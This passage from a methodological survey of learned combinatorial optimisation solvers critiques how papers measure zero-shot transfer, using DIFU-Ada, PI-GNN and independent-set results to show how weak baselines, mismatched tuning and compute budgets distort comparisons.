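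recovered fraction = (floor gap − policy gap) / (floor gap − specialist gap).

The value is 0 if the policy equals the floor and 1 if it equals the specialist. It is negative if the policy does worse than the floor, and above 1 if the policy beats the specialist. These readings assume that the specialist is clearly better than the floor.

For prize-collecting TSP with 20 customers, the gaps are 19.21 per cent for unguided DIFUSCO, 4.20 per cent for DIFU-Ada and 2.76 per cent for the attention model:

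(19.21 − 4.20) / (19.21 − 2.76) = 15.01 / 16.45 = 0.91.

This looks like a strong result. With 100 customers, the same calculation gives

(32.31 − 9.61) / (32.31 − 28.98) = 22.70 / 3.33 = 6.8.

Taken literally, DIFU-Ada recovered nearly seven times the benefit of training on the target problem. The ratio is so high because its denominator is tiny. The specialist, a network supposedly trained for the problem, did only 3.3 percentage points better than a solver that ignores prizes and penalties, so the specialist is the first thing to doubt.

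The fraction is also unstable when its denominator is small. Moving the attention model's gap by one point in either direction changes the fraction to 5.2 or 9.7 with 100 customers, and to 0.86 or 0.97 with 20.

If the specialist is worse than the floor, even the sign of the recovered fraction is misleading. With 50 customers, the attention model (the specialist) has a gap of 18.20 per cent and unguided DIFUSCO (the floor) has a gap of 15.97 per cent. DIFU-Ada has a much smaller gap, 3.57 per cent, but its recovered fraction is −5.6. A policy with a gap of 20 per cent, worse than all three, would get +1.8. Papers should therefore report the three gaps next to the fraction, and omit the fraction when the floor and the specialist are close together or in the wrong order.

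### DIFU-Ada against a true specialist

Kool and colleagues trained a separate attention model for each problem size and found that each model specialised in its own size. Their greedy gap on prize-collecting TSP with 100 customers was 4.46 per cent, whereas Lei and colleagues list 28.98 per cent. Lin and colleagues repeated the training and got 4.52 per cent, so the lower figure is reliable.

All the gaps below are for greedy decoding.

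| Customers | Unguided DIFUSCO (%) | DIFU-Ada (%) | Attention model in Lei and colleagues' comparison (%) | Attention model trained by Kool and colleagues at this size (%) | Fraction, first attention model | Fraction, second attention model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19.21 | 4.20 | 2.76 | 1.62 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 15.97 | 3.57 | 18.20 | 2.66 | −5.6 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 32.31 | 9.61 | 28.98 | 4.46 | 6.8 | 0.82 |

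The last column combines results from different papers, which is risky if their instances differ, but here they seem to match. The costs and gaps Lei and colleagues report for DIFU-Ada imply average reference costs of about 3.17, 4.47 and 5.94 for the three sizes. The best averages in Lin and colleagues' tests are within about 1 per cent of these, at 3.13, 4.48 and 5.98.

When the opponent is a true specialist, the fractions are plausible and fairly stable. DIFU-Ada loses at every size but makes up most of the difference between the unguided solver and the specialist. The specialist does better still when it keeps the best of 1,280 samples. Against the gaps Lin and colleagues report for the attention model with sampling, DIFU-Ada's fractions are 0.81, 0.82 and 0.74.

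These fractions measure the benefit of steering the network, because the floor already uses the TSP weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 rounds with the formula and untrained weights reached a gap of 12 per cent with 100 customers. TSP training would then have covered only (12 − 9.61) / (12 − 4.46) = 0.32 of the distance to the specialist. The estimated benefit of TSP training could therefore depend heavily on the missing experiment with untrained weights.

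The orienteering results are similar. Lei and colleagues state that prizes were random numbers between 0 and 1. Twenty such prizes would add up to 10 on average, yet DIFU-Ada collects 10.24 on the 20-customer instances without exceeding the length limit. The prizes were almost certainly all 1, as in Lin and colleagues' tests, whose best average totals match those Lei and colleagues report. Lin and colleagues' attention model, trained at each size, has greedy gaps of 2.68, 4.39 and 5.75 per cent, which gives DIFU-Ada recovered fractions of 0.96, 0.97 and 0.84. If the prizes were equal, though, these tests don't show whether the formula can make a TSP network weigh a large prize against a long detour.

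### Why the attention model did so badly

Lei and colleagues don't state what instance size the attention model was trained on. They describe the comparison as a test of single models across several sizes, and the attention model's gap is about ten times as large with 100 customers as with 20. A network trained on instances with 20 customers could produce this pattern.

A change in city layout could also produce gaps like those that Lei and colleagues list. *ASP* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method that generates difficult instances and gradually increases their size. In its tests, the attention models were trained on uniform maps, with a separate model for each size, and then tested on maps where random noise had shifted the cities. Their gaps on prize-collecting TSP were 2.88, 17.95 and 29.24 per cent. These are within 0.3 points of Lei and colleagues' figures, although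 each model was tested on the size it was trained for. The effect on TSP was larger. With 100 cities, the attention model's gap was 53 per cent on the shifted maps, while Kool and colleagues measured 4.53 per cent on uniform ones.

Other evidence also points to layout. Lei and colleagues follow the evaluation strategy of *ASP* and copy several results from it. The classical solver OR-Tools has a gap of 10.33 per cent with 100 customers in their comparison and 8.33 per cent in *ASP*, but only 1.56 per cent in Lin and colleagues' tests on uniform maps. DIFU-Ada's gaps in Lei and colleagues' comparison are 4.45, 8.43 and 16.22 per cent, all larger than in the same-size test. If the two tests differed only in size, a single model should do equally well in both at its training size.

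So layout is the more likely cause, although Lei and colleagues describe their maps only as random points in a square. Either way, the attention model is not a specialist, because a specialist must be trained on the target size and distribution. If the layouts differed, the 0.91 for 20 customers is no more valid than the 6.8, because the floor and the specialist were then tested on different maps.

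### What the average hides

The average gap is 9.70 per cent for DIFU-Ada and 16.65 per cent for the attention model, but the difference varies with problem size. DIFU-Ada is 1.7 points worse with 20 customers, 9.8 points better with 50 and 12.8 points better with 100. Its lead comes entirely from the two sizes where the attention model performs at or near the level of a solver that ignores the prizes. Kool and colleagues' size-matched models have an average gap of 2.9 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for DIFU-Ada in the same-size test.

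DIFU-Ada also has the best average of the learned solvers in Lei and colleagues' comparison, but it is the best of them at only one size, 50 customers. The attention models do better with 20 customers, and the network trained with *ASP* does better with 100, where its gap is 11.56 per cent against 16.22 for DIFU-Ada. A solver can have the best average because it has no very bad result. That is an advantage for someone who needs one model for every size, but a better average is poor evidence that zero-shot transfer beats training on the target.

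The fine-tuned opponent has the same weakness. Lei and colleagues list a gap of 25.19 per cent for Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned network with 100 customers and 1,280 samples, while Lin and colleagues report 1.00 per cent. Before using a specialist as an opponent, researchers should check that it reproduces its published result on its own training distribution.

### Reading wins, ties and losses

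A win over the floor is evidence that the part the floor lacks helps, even if the floor is weak. A win over a specialist shows little unless the specialist is strong. For larger instances of prize-collecting TSP, Lei and colleagues compare DIFU-Ada with several networks trained on that problem, including the attention model and GLOP-S.

| Customers | Attention model, average cost | GLOP-S, average cost | DIFU-Ada, average cost |
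|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 34.8 | 19.8 | 21.7 |

With 1,000 customers, DIFU-Ada's solutions had objective values 38 per cent lower than the attention model's and 10 per cent higher than those of GLOP-S (lower is better). Someone who tested only against the attention model would conclude that training on the target is unnecessary. The opponent should be the strongest target-trained solver available, which may not be the obvious one. On bin packing, for example, DeepACO was a much stronger opponent than CALM for AHD Agent.

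A tie with a strong specialist is excellent evidence of transfer if the test separates good solvers from bad ones. If the instances are so easy that every method finds the optimum, a tie shows very little.

A tie with a simple method is a warning that a learned policy may add little. For orienteering, Lin and colleagues include a hand-written rule, published by Tsiligirides in 1984, that builds tours at random but is more likely to pick promising customers. The best of many such tours has gaps of 0.85, 4.46 and 8.56 per cent for the three problem sizes, compared with 3.11, 4.63 and 8.06 per cent for DIFU-Ada. The two are nearly level except with 20 customers, where the rule is clearly better. DIFU-Ada easily beats its floor on this problem, so its adaptation works, but it does no better overall than a short orienteering program that needs no training.

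If the policy loses to a baseline with the learned part removed, the result shows negative transfer. If it loses to search from scratch, the transferred system was not worth using in that test, even if some of what it had learned was relevant.

A loss to a true specialist doesn't refute transfer, because the specialist had training that the policy lacked. The loss should be read alongside the policy's improvement over the unguided solver. With 100 customers, DIFU-Ada's gap is more than twice that of the size-matched attention model (9.61 against 4.46 per cent), but 70 per cent smaller than the unguided solver's. A policy with a gap of 30 per cent would lose to the same specialist, but it would barely improve on the unguided solver.

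### Should only the best available solver count?

There is a good case for ignoring the first four opponents and comparing a policy only with the best known solution. A delivery firm wants cheap routes and does not care where a solver's rules came from. On orienteering with 100 customers, the classical solver Compass takes 6.7 seconds and provides the reference solutions, while DIFU-Ada takes 2.9 seconds and collects 8 per cent less prize value. Few users would give up that much to save about four seconds. The comparison is also hard to manipulate, because researchers can undertrain a specialist or pick a weak floor, but neither choice changes the best known solution.

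Kool and colleagues aimed to show that one flexible method can learn heuristics for several problems, not to beat specialised TSP solvers such as Concorde. Such a method would be most valuable on problems for which nobody has written a good heuristic, where the best available solver may be a general-purpose one. These solvers can be weak. In Lin and colleagues' tests with 100 customers, the exact solver Gurobi had a gap of 27 per cent on orienteering after 30 seconds per instance, and it found no solutions to prize-collecting TSP. DIFU-Ada's gap on orienteering was 8 per cent.

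Researchers need good reference solutions to measure gaps, which is a good reason to study transfer on problems that already have excellent solvers, but a weaker reason to call the resulting policy useful. On a new problem, the realistic alternative to a transferred policy is often a simple heuristic that someone could write in an afternoon, and Tsiligirides's rule shows how well such a heuristic can perform. Comparisons with the floor and the specialist can establish that something transferred, but a claim of practical value requires a comparison with the best solver a user could actually get.

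### What target data can buy

Language models have made it much easier to get a custom solver, as long as some target instances are available. In *Distribution-Aware Programming*, Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solvers for 21 distributions, three from each of seven problems. The model had 64 training and 32 validation instances for each distribution, and the researchers tested the finished solver on 500 others. By comparison, Lin and colleagues' networks trained on 64 million instances at the largest size.

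Instances within a distribution share some hidden structure. The language model guesses this structure, writes a program to measure it in the training instances, and writes a solver that uses the measurements. Validation results guide several rounds of revision. The finished solver is ordinary code that runs without the language model.

For example, one task is to choose how much of each product to make when several resources are limited. The general method is to solve a linear program. If the same resource is the bottleneck in every instance, a solver can instead rank products by value per unit of that resource and work down the list, which is much faster.

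Koganti and colleagues score solution quality so that 1 is optimal. The times below are relative to their own solvers, which took about 13 milliseconds per instance.

| Solver | Average quality | Relative time |
|---|---|---|
| Written from 96 target instances, with revisions | 0.971 | 1 |
| Written by Codex in one attempt | 0.987 | 4.5 |
| Best existing solver, chosen on the validation instances | 0.981 | 43 |
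| Fast, good heuristic for each problem | 0.862 | 529 |

The main benefit of the target data was speed. Using the validation instances only to choose among existing solvers gave slightly better solutions but took 43 times as long to run. Choosing a solver this way is also a sensible way to pick the classical opponent for a transferred policy, because it uses no test results.

The step that looks for structure seems to help. On seven of the distributions, the full method scored 0.040 higher on average than a version with the same number of drafts and the same feedback but without that step. On graph colouring, however, the custom solvers averaged 0.868, well below a neural network trained on smaller sets of instances from the same distributions.

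Writing the solver has an upfront cost. If it takes two hours of computing and saves four seconds per instance, it pays for itself after 1,800 instances. Koganti and colleagues also prove a bound on how much running time is lost by seeing only m sample instances instead of knowing the whole distribution:

loss ≤ B × √((ℓ + 1) × ln 2 / 2m),

where B is the longest possible running time and ℓ is the maximum length of the program in bits. For 64 instances and a program of only 1,000 bits, the bound is 2.3 × B, which is longer than any program in the set can run. Reducing it to a tenth of B would take about 35,000 instances. The good results from 64 instances therefore depend on the language model making sensible guesses, which the bound doesn't take into account.

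Koganti and colleagues also used instances from the PACE programming competitions to compare against solvers built for the same task. One task was dominating set, where the goal is to pick the fewest nodes such that every other node is linked to one of them. The custom solver took 2.9 seconds on average. The competition solvers found sets about 3 per cent smaller but took 75 to 125 times as long. When three of them were stopped after 10 seconds, none matched the custom solver, but all three beat it after 30 seconds.

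The largest reported speedup, more than 34,000 times, comes from a contest for exact solvers, which have to find the optimum. The custom solver's answers were 3.4 per cent worse than those of the best solver that finished every instance. The speedup is real, but much of it probably comes from not having to find the optimum.

A solver of this kind is a demanding opponent for a zero-shot policy, because many users with a new problem could collect 96 instances of it. Koganti and colleagues did not test a transferred policy, and they warn that their solvers may do worse if the distribution changes. A useful experiment would give the language model 4, 16 and then 64 target instances and record how many it needs before its solver outperforms a policy transferred from TSP. That number would measure the value of the transfer in target instances.

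## How should computing budget, tuning and knowledge of the target be matched?

Researchers should give a transferred policy and the solvers it is compared with similar computing budgets, tuning and information about the target, and report any differences that remain. A difference in any one of these can decide the result. In a 2026 test, re-tuning alone raised one solver's score from 0.22 to 0.92. In DIFU-Ada's comparison on prize-collecting TSP, two local search programs have average gaps of 0.36 per cent and 140 per cent.

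### Four budgets

A learned solver uses computing time at four stages: training on the source problem, training on the target, trying out drafts or settings during design, and solving the final instances. *Boosting Cross-problem Generalization in Diffusion-Based Neural Combinatorial Solver via Inference Time Adaptation* lists 3.5 days of training for the attention model, which is its entire training, and "0 day" for DIFU-Ada, which is correct only for training on the target. DIFU-Ada runs on DIFUSCO's TSP weights, with a separate set for each of three sizes, and the paper does not state how much computing time it took to train them. DIFUSCO also learned from solved TSP maps, which took solver time to produce.

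The computing time spent training the TSP weights can be counted as zero for someone who downloads them finished, but a claim that transfer saves computing time overall has to include it.

Reporting zero training on the target problems also leaves out design work. Lei and colleagues tried several numbers of search rounds and several constraint weights on prize-collecting TSP and orienteering before fixing both settings. This probably took little time compared with training, but it gave them feedback from the target problems.

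### When does a shared model become cheaper?

Suppose a shared model costs S to train on the source and A to adapt to each target, and a specialist costs T to train for each target. Each target has N instances to solve, which take the shared model g and the specialist s per instance. For K targets, the shared model is cheaper if

S + K × (A + N × g) < K × (T + N × s).

Solving for K gives

K > S / (T − A − N × (g − s)),

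as long as the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, the shared model never becomes cheaper.

For example, if T is the 3.5 days listed for the attention model, and we assume that source training takes 12 days and adaptation takes half a day per target, then K must exceed 12 / (3.5 − 0.5) = 4, ignoring solving time. The shared model therefore takes less total time when there are at least five targets. With only two targets, as in DIFU-Ada's experiments, it would take 13 days, compared with 7 for two specialists.

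Solving time can greatly change how many targets a shared model needs before it saves time overall. On prize-collecting TSP with 100 customers, DIFU-Ada, the shared model, takes 2.87 seconds per instance, while the attention model takes 0.15 seconds with greedy decoding. With 50,000 instances per target, the difference adds up to 1.6 days per target, and the shared model needs nine targets to save time overall. Above about 95,000 instances per target, it doesn't save time for any number of targets.

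If the user also needs a TSP solver, the source model replaces a TSP specialist, so S should be reduced by the computing time that specialist would need. In the example without solving time, S falls to 8.5 days and three targets are enough. The formula assumes that both options produce equally good solutions. If the shared model's routes are 5 per cent longer, a delivery firm may lose more on fuel than it saves on training.

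### Time, evaluations or money

A single time limit can hide which solver is better. For larger prize-collecting instances, Lei and colleagues report OR-Tools results at two time limits. The times below are for 128 instances.

| Solver | Total time | Average cost, 500 customers | Average cost, 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Tools | 1 hour | 15.0 | 24.9 |
| DIFU-Ada | 7 to 8 minutes | 14.5 | 21.7 |
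| OR-Tools | 16 hours | 14.4 | 20.6 |

DIFU-Ada beats the one-hour run but loses to the 16-hour run at both sizes. The OR-Tools results come from another paper, so the hardware probably differs too. It is safer to run each competing method at several budgets, as Chacón Sartori and colleagues did for GEAKG, and plot solution quality against time.

Wall-clock time also depends on how many instances a graphics card handles at once. In batches, the attention model can solve 10,000 prize-collecting instances with 100 customers in five seconds, or 0.0005 seconds each. Lei and colleagues report 0.15 seconds per instance, which is 300 times as long, probably because they solved the instances one at a time. Batch times are useful to a firm that plans thousands of routes overnight, while a dispatcher waiting for one route needs the single-instance time. A comparison should use the same kind of time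 for every solver.

A budget counted in evaluations doesn't depend on hardware, and it works well when evaluations take most of the time, as with slow simulations. It works less well when the steps between evaluations take a lot of computation. Lv and colleagues ran AHD Agent and EoH with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to design TSP construction rules. AHD Agent needed 18 program tests and EoH needed 100, but a search cost 5.4 cents with AHD Agent and 2.7 cents with EoH. Using AHD Agent's tools to inspect the design instances also doesn't count towards its limit on program tests.

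Money is the most practical common unit for computing time on processors and graphics cards. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) compared solvers for maximum independent set. They allowed classical solvers 24 hours on one processor thread and most learned solvers 96 hours of training on an A100 graphics card. If a thread costs 5 cents an hour and the card costs 2 dollars an hour, these limits cost $1.20 and $192. Papers should also report the hardware and the hours, because prices change.

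### Two local searches with the same name

DIFU-Ada's comparison has two rows for iterated local search, labelled "C++" and "Python 10x". These are two separate open-source programs, although the labels suggest one algorithm in two programming languages. The C++ program usually runs once per instance, while the Python program makes ten much shorter runs.

The two averages also measure different things. At 50 and 100 customers, the C++ program's solutions are the reference, so its gap is zero by definition. Its average of 0.36 per cent is therefore a third of its 1.07 per cent gap at 20 customers. Lei and colleagues copied the Python row from *ASP*, which probably used maps with a different layout.

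The Python program is still a poor baseline. In an earlier test on uniform maps with 100 customers, its solutions had an average objective value of 24.0, against 6.0 for the C++ program (lower is better). Visiting every customer in nearest-neighbour order would give about 9.7. The Python program therefore either searches badly or had barely started when it stopped, and a slower programming language is at most part of the explanation. Researchers should check that a baseline beats a trivial solution before using it.

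### PI-GNN before and after tuning

PI-GNN, a neural network for graph problems that Amazon researchers published in 2022, shows how much tuning can matter. It gives every node i of a graph a number xᵢ between 0 and 1 and trains until these numbers minimise a cost formula. For maximum independent set, the formula is

−Σ xᵢ + P × Σ xᵢxⱼ.

The first sum rewards chosen nodes, and the second adds a penalty P for every link whose ends are both chosen. PI-GNN normally trains on the instance it is solving, so it needs no separate training set.

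PI-GNN's developers reported that it matched or beat existing solvers and could handle millions of variables. On independent set, they compared it with only one algorithm, whose running time grew almost as the cube of the number of nodes. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared it with a much simpler greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the node with the fewest remaining links to the set, then deletes that node and its neighbours from the graph. On random graphs with five links per node, the greedy algorithm found sets 6 per cent larger than PI-GNN's. At a million nodes, it was more than 10,000 times faster.

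In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2023), PI-GNN's developers, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, replaced the network's architecture with another standard one and raised P from 2 to 10. PI-GNN then matched the greedy rule on graphs with three links per node, at about 94.7 per cent of a theoretical upper bound, but remained slightly behind on graphs with five. They also argued that greedy rules do unusually well on sparse random graphs, that real graphs have hubs and other structure, and that PI-GNN applies to many other problems.

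These are reasonable objections to a general conclusion about neural networks, but they don't show that the original claim holds for independent set. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi report that simulated annealing reaches 98.4 per cent of the same bound on graphs with three links per node, so a method that only matches the greedy rule is still far behind the best solvers. Schuetz and colleagues reply that such solvers usually cannot handle millions of variables.

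The reply also sped up the step that checks solutions. PI-GNN's total time then grew as n^0.8, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy rule. At these rates PI-GNN must eventually become faster, but this may happen only on very large graphs. If the greedy rule were still 100 times faster at a million nodes, PI-GNN would catch up only on graphs about 500,000 times larger (100^(1/0.35)).

*Projecting Latent RL Actions* (Terranova, Cabellos-Aparicio and colleagues, May 2026) tested PI-GNN on weighted MaxCut, the task of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that the links between them have the largest total weight. PI-GNN ran once with its original settings and again after re-tuning. The paper's own solver is an agent trained by trial and error. Both methods trained on one graph and then solved others. A score of 1 equals the best solution from a long heuristic search. Simulated annealing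 matched that solution on 98 of 101 graphs.

| Solver | Trained on a small graph | Trained on a medium graph | Trained on a large graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-GNN, original settings | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| PI-GNN, re-tuned | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Terranova and colleagues' agent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The agent's average lead is 0.49 with the original settings and 0.02 after re-tuning. The original settings were for unweighted MaxCut, so their failure here is not surprising, but a paper that reported only the first row would have made the agent look far better than it is.

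The re-tuned comparison is also slightly uneven. Terranova and colleagues tuned PI-GNN on separate MaxCut graphs but tuned their own agent only on TSP, with 25 trials. The agent might also improve with tuning on MaxCut. Because this imbalance favors PI-GNN, the agent's small lead is more convincing as evidence of transfer.

A good general procedure is to give every system the same number of tuning trials on the same design set and report results with both the published and the re-tuned settings. For a transferred policy, only the result without target tuning is zero-shot. The re-tuned result shows how much of any performance loss better settings could recover.

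### When a simple rule does as well

Sometimes a learned solver gets its results from the ordinary code around the network. Li, Chen and Koltun (2018) published a tree search for independent set in which a network estimates how likely each node is to belong to the best set. The search also uses local search and graph reduction, which simplifies a graph without losing its best solution. In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) reimplemented the method and replaced the network's estimates with random numbers.

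Replacing the trained network with random numbers hardly changed the results. On 500 graphs derived from logic problems, the average set had 426.25 nodes with the network and 426.48 with random numbers. The random version had two extra search features, so its small lead is not evidence that random numbers work better. With the network but without reduction and local search, the method found a solution for only 2 of the 500 graphs within 30 seconds. Böther and colleagues also examined LwD, a solver trained by reinforcement learning, and found that its good results did come from its network.

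Xia and colleagues raised a similar doubt about TSP heatmaps in 2024. They replaced the learned heatmap with a simple formula that scores shorter links higher, kept the tree search, and outperformed several learned heatmaps. Their result concerns heatmaps followed by a long search, so it is weaker evidence about solvers that decode greedily. It still suggests that any heatmap solver should at least beat the same search with a heatmap based only on distance, which is easy to compute.

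By 2025, several newer learned solvers for independent set were available, and Wu and colleagues tested them on random graphs. They trained each solver on 4,000 graphs of the same kind as the test graphs, which is easier than transferring to a different kind. The learned solvers and the greedy rule all kept the best of 20 attempts. The table gives the average number of nodes in the independent sets found, so higher is better.

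| Solver | Learned | 1,000 nodes, 10 links each | 1,000 nodes, 30 links each | 3,000 nodes, 30 links each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KaMIS (classical) | No | 316.1 | 163.8 | 493.1 |
| LwD | Yes | 311.3 | 158.4 | 473.3 |
| PCQO (gradient descent on a formula) | No | 310.0 | 158.6 | 464.3 |
| DIFUSCO | Yes | 303.9 | 143.8 | 413.4 |
| Greedy rule | No | 303.3 | 151.0 | 451.9 |
| LTFT | Yes | 297.0 | 150.0 | 449.0 |

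KaMIS gets the best results everywhere, using a single processor thread. LwD clearly beats the greedy rule, but DIFUSCO does worse than the greedy rule on the denser graphs, and adding local search raises DIFUSCO's result in the last column only to 442.8. LTFT seems to have largely learned the greedy rule. On most graphs with at least 30 links per node, it picked a node with the fewest links more than 85 per cent of the time.

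Wu and colleagues mostly used default settings for the learned solvers. Given what happened with PI-GNN, it would be unwise to assume these results are the best those solvers can do. On real graphs, by contrast, most solvers found sets of nearly the same size, probably because the graphs were easy.

Strong classical baselines were still ahead on these graph problems in 2026. Terranova and colleagues' agent reached about 95 per cent of simulated annealing's solution quality on MaxCut. But the best learned solvers in Ba and colleagues' survey almost tie with LKH-3 on random 100-city TSP.

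### Knowledge of the target that is easy to miss

A policy can be "zero-shot" and still get a lot of help with the target problem from hand-written code. In orienteering on the five-city map, suppose the tour starts at A, the limit is 45 kilometres and each other city holds one prize. A mask permits only moves that leave enough distance to return to A, so even a solver that chooses at random among the permitted cities until none is left never breaks the limit. This random solver collects 2.2 prizes on average, and the most any tour can collect is 3. The best of ten random tours collects all 3 about 90 per cent of the time. A network with this mask deserves credit only if it does better than the random solver with the same number of attempts.

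The table lists six ways knowledge of the target can enter and, for each, what a paper should disclose and an ablation that measures its effect.

| Knowledge | Example | What to disclose | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective gradient | DIFU-Ada's cost formula | The formula, its constants and the number of times the solver uses it | Use the formula with untrained weights, or with no network |
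| Feasibility mask | The return rule in orienteering | Every rule that the code enforces | Choose at random among permitted moves |
| Seed heuristic | The program that AHD Agent starts from | The code and its score on the target | Start without it, or score it unchanged |
| Hand-made encoding | URS's markers for depots and pickup points | Who designed it, and which problems they had in mind | Remove the added features, or give them to the opponent |
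| Design-set feedback | Scores for draft programs, or trials of settings | The number of instances, tests and revisions | Withhold the scores, or use scores from the source problem |
| Language-model pretraining | Published knapsack heuristics in the training text | The model, its training cutoff and the age of the problem | Use the base model, and alter the problem's rules |

A solver can do well without any learning by following the gradient of its objective. PCQO has no training phase and follows the gradient of a formula for independent set. In Wu and colleagues' tests, it beat DIFUSCO in all three columns of the results table, even though DIFUSCO had trained on graphs that matched the test graphs. PCQO does need careful tuning.

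Giving competing methods the same information is often as useful as removing it from the method being tested. Lv and colleagues gave EoH and ReEvo the output of all AHD Agent's tools at every step, which helped them only a little and sometimes made them worse. AHD Agent's lead therefore can't come from extra information about the design instances alone. The effect of seed heuristics would be easy to check in the same way, because AHD Agent's training included sessions both with and without them.

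The effect of language-model pretraining is the hardest to isolate, because nobody can remove what a finished model has learned about one problem. Comparing a model that has had extra training with its base model keeps the pretraining the same, but the extra training may have made the model better at recalling published heuristics. Renaming cities as warehouses is unlikely to stop a model from recognising a travelling salesman problem.

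Changing a rule is a better test. In an altered orienteering problem, for example, a prize might count only if the tour visits a paired city first. Published formulas that divide each prize by its distance would then be much less useful. If training improves the model about as much on the altered problem as on the standard one, the improvement probably does not come from better recall of orienteering heuristics.

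## How should domains be held out and results scored?

A fair test of transfer keeps the whole target domain out of training and tuning, counts failed instances against the solver, and repeats both training and testing. Many tests labelled out-of-distribution hold out much less. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025), for example, tests a shift from uniform maps to clustered or mixed ones. On clustered maps, the gap rises from 1.07 to 1.41 per cent on TSP and from 4.53 to 5.12 per cent on vehicle routing. The solver performs well on the new layout, but it was trained on both problems, so the test does not measure transfer to a new problem.

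### Holding out a whole domain

To test transfer to a new problem, researchers have to remove every instance of that problem from training. To test transfer to a new domain, they also have to remove the target's close relatives, such as vertex cover when the target is independent set. It helps to write down what each target shares with the training problems. For a policy trained on TSP, the list might look like this:

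| Target | Input | Solution | Relation to TSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering | Locations and prizes | A tour of some locations | Contains a TSP, once the locations are chosen |
| Quadratic assignment | Distances and traffic | One location per facility | Includes TSP as a special case |
| Job-shop scheduling | Processing times and machine orders | An order of jobs on each machine | Both need good orderings |
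| Bin packing | Item sizes | Groups of items | No obvious one |

Orienteering is a weaker test than bin packing for a routing policy because the policy can reuse much of what it learned about routes. Good routes still link neighbouring cities and avoid crossings, so the policy only has to learn which cities to skip. In bin packing, suppose each bin holds 10 units and the items have sizes 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The best packing puts 6 with 4, and 5 with 3 and 2. The items have no locations and their order within a bin doesn't matter, so the policy can't directly use what it learned about good tours.

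Test data can also leak when different domains are built from the same raw data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) describe an image benchmark whose domains are handwritten digits rotated by different angles. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain, which they regard as leaking test data, so they gave each domain its own digits. The equivalent mistake in routing would be to train a solver on TSP maps and then test it on orienteering problems made by adding prizes to the same maps.

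### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Researchers must pick one of the many versions of a network, called checkpoints, saved during training. Suppose the target domain is job-shop scheduling, where 20 checkpoints all have a true gap of 10 per cent, and each measured gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest measured gap will be about 8.1 per cent on average, and the apparent improvement will disappear on new instances. If the checkpoints really differ, choosing the best one on the target domain gives an improvement that holds on new instances, but the policy is no longer zero-shot.

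Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods for training image classifiers to work on new kinds of images. They found that ordinary training, when carefully tuned, did at least as well as the specialised methods. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites their further observation that most of the specialised methods' gains on one benchmark vanished when researchers could not use the test domain to choose settings.

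Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept choosing settings on the test domain as a valid benchmark. When they include results chosen this way for comparison, they label them, allow 20 settings per method and use only the final checkpoint. One of their alternatives is to leave out each training domain in turn, pick the settings that do best on the omitted domains, and retrain on all the training domains.

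A policy trained only on TSP has no second training domain to leave out when choosing settings, and choosing them on TSP maps alone may favour settings that fit TSP too closely. If the target is job-shop scheduling, linear ordering can serve as a validation domain, used only for selection. Suppose setting A has a gap of 3 per cent on TSP and 25 per cent on linear ordering, while setting B has gaps of 4 and 15 per cent. B is probably the better choice. Linear ordering may be a poor guide to job-shop scheduling, but that would make the policy look worse rather than better.

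Testing on several domains also helps. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that researchers can easily tune their settings to a single test domain. This is harder when they must use the same settings for three domains.

### Public libraries and familiar instances

*Guidelines for the Computational Testing of Machine Learning approaches* (Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo, 2021) recommends using established public instances wherever possible. The VRP-REP library, for example, covers more than 50 kinds of vehicle routing problem and lists the best known solutions. Random instances can be misleadingly easy. *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms* (Johnson, 2001) describes programs that solved random travelling salesman problems with direction-dependent distances and many thousands of cities, but struggled with public instances of 53 cities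 or fewer.

Public benchmark libraries have their own bias. Hooker (1995) points out in *Testing Heuristics* that a benchmark usually enters the literature in a paper whose algorithm does well on it. Later algorithms are more likely to get published if they also do well on it. After a few decades, the problems and the algorithms suit each other, and a new method with different strengths looks worse than it is.

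Language models add the risk that their training text contains the answers. The job-shop instance ft10 dates from 1963, and many papers mention its optimum of 930. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark for heuristics written by language models, excludes TSP and SAT because of this risk. It accepts a problem only if the most-cited paper on it has fewer than 1,000 citations, and it keeps hundreds of instances private. Bin packing and job-shop scheduling would almost certainly exceed the citation limit, so bin packing may be easier for a language model than one would expect from how much it differs from TSP.

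A practical compromise is to report results on library instances alongside results on new instances generated after the policy is final. Taillard's job-shop instances came from a published random generator, so anyone can make more of the same kind. A policy that does much better on the original instances than on the new ones has probably benefited from earlier exposure to the originals.

### Why gaps from different problems don't average

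A 5 per cent gap is poor in bin packing but excellent for a simple rule in job-shop scheduling. In the invented example below, the floor is the policy without its learned part, and the last column averages the recovered fractions for the two problems.

| | Bin packing gap (%) | Job-shop gap (%) | Average gap (%) | Average recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 4 | 30 | 17 | 0 |
| Specialist | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
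| Policy P | 4 | 24 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Policy Q | 1.5 | 27 | 14.25 | 0.49 |

P has the better average gap, although it learned nothing useful for bin packing. Q comes close to the specialist on bin packing, but the job-shop gaps are so large that they determine which average is better.

Gaps also depend on fixed parts of the objective that no solver can change. If the best schedule takes 100 hours and the policy's takes 110, the gap is 10 per cent. If every schedule also needs a fixed start-up time of 100 hours, the gap falls to 5 per cent, although the policy has made the same decisions. On a single instance, the recovered fraction stays the same because the start-up time cancels out.

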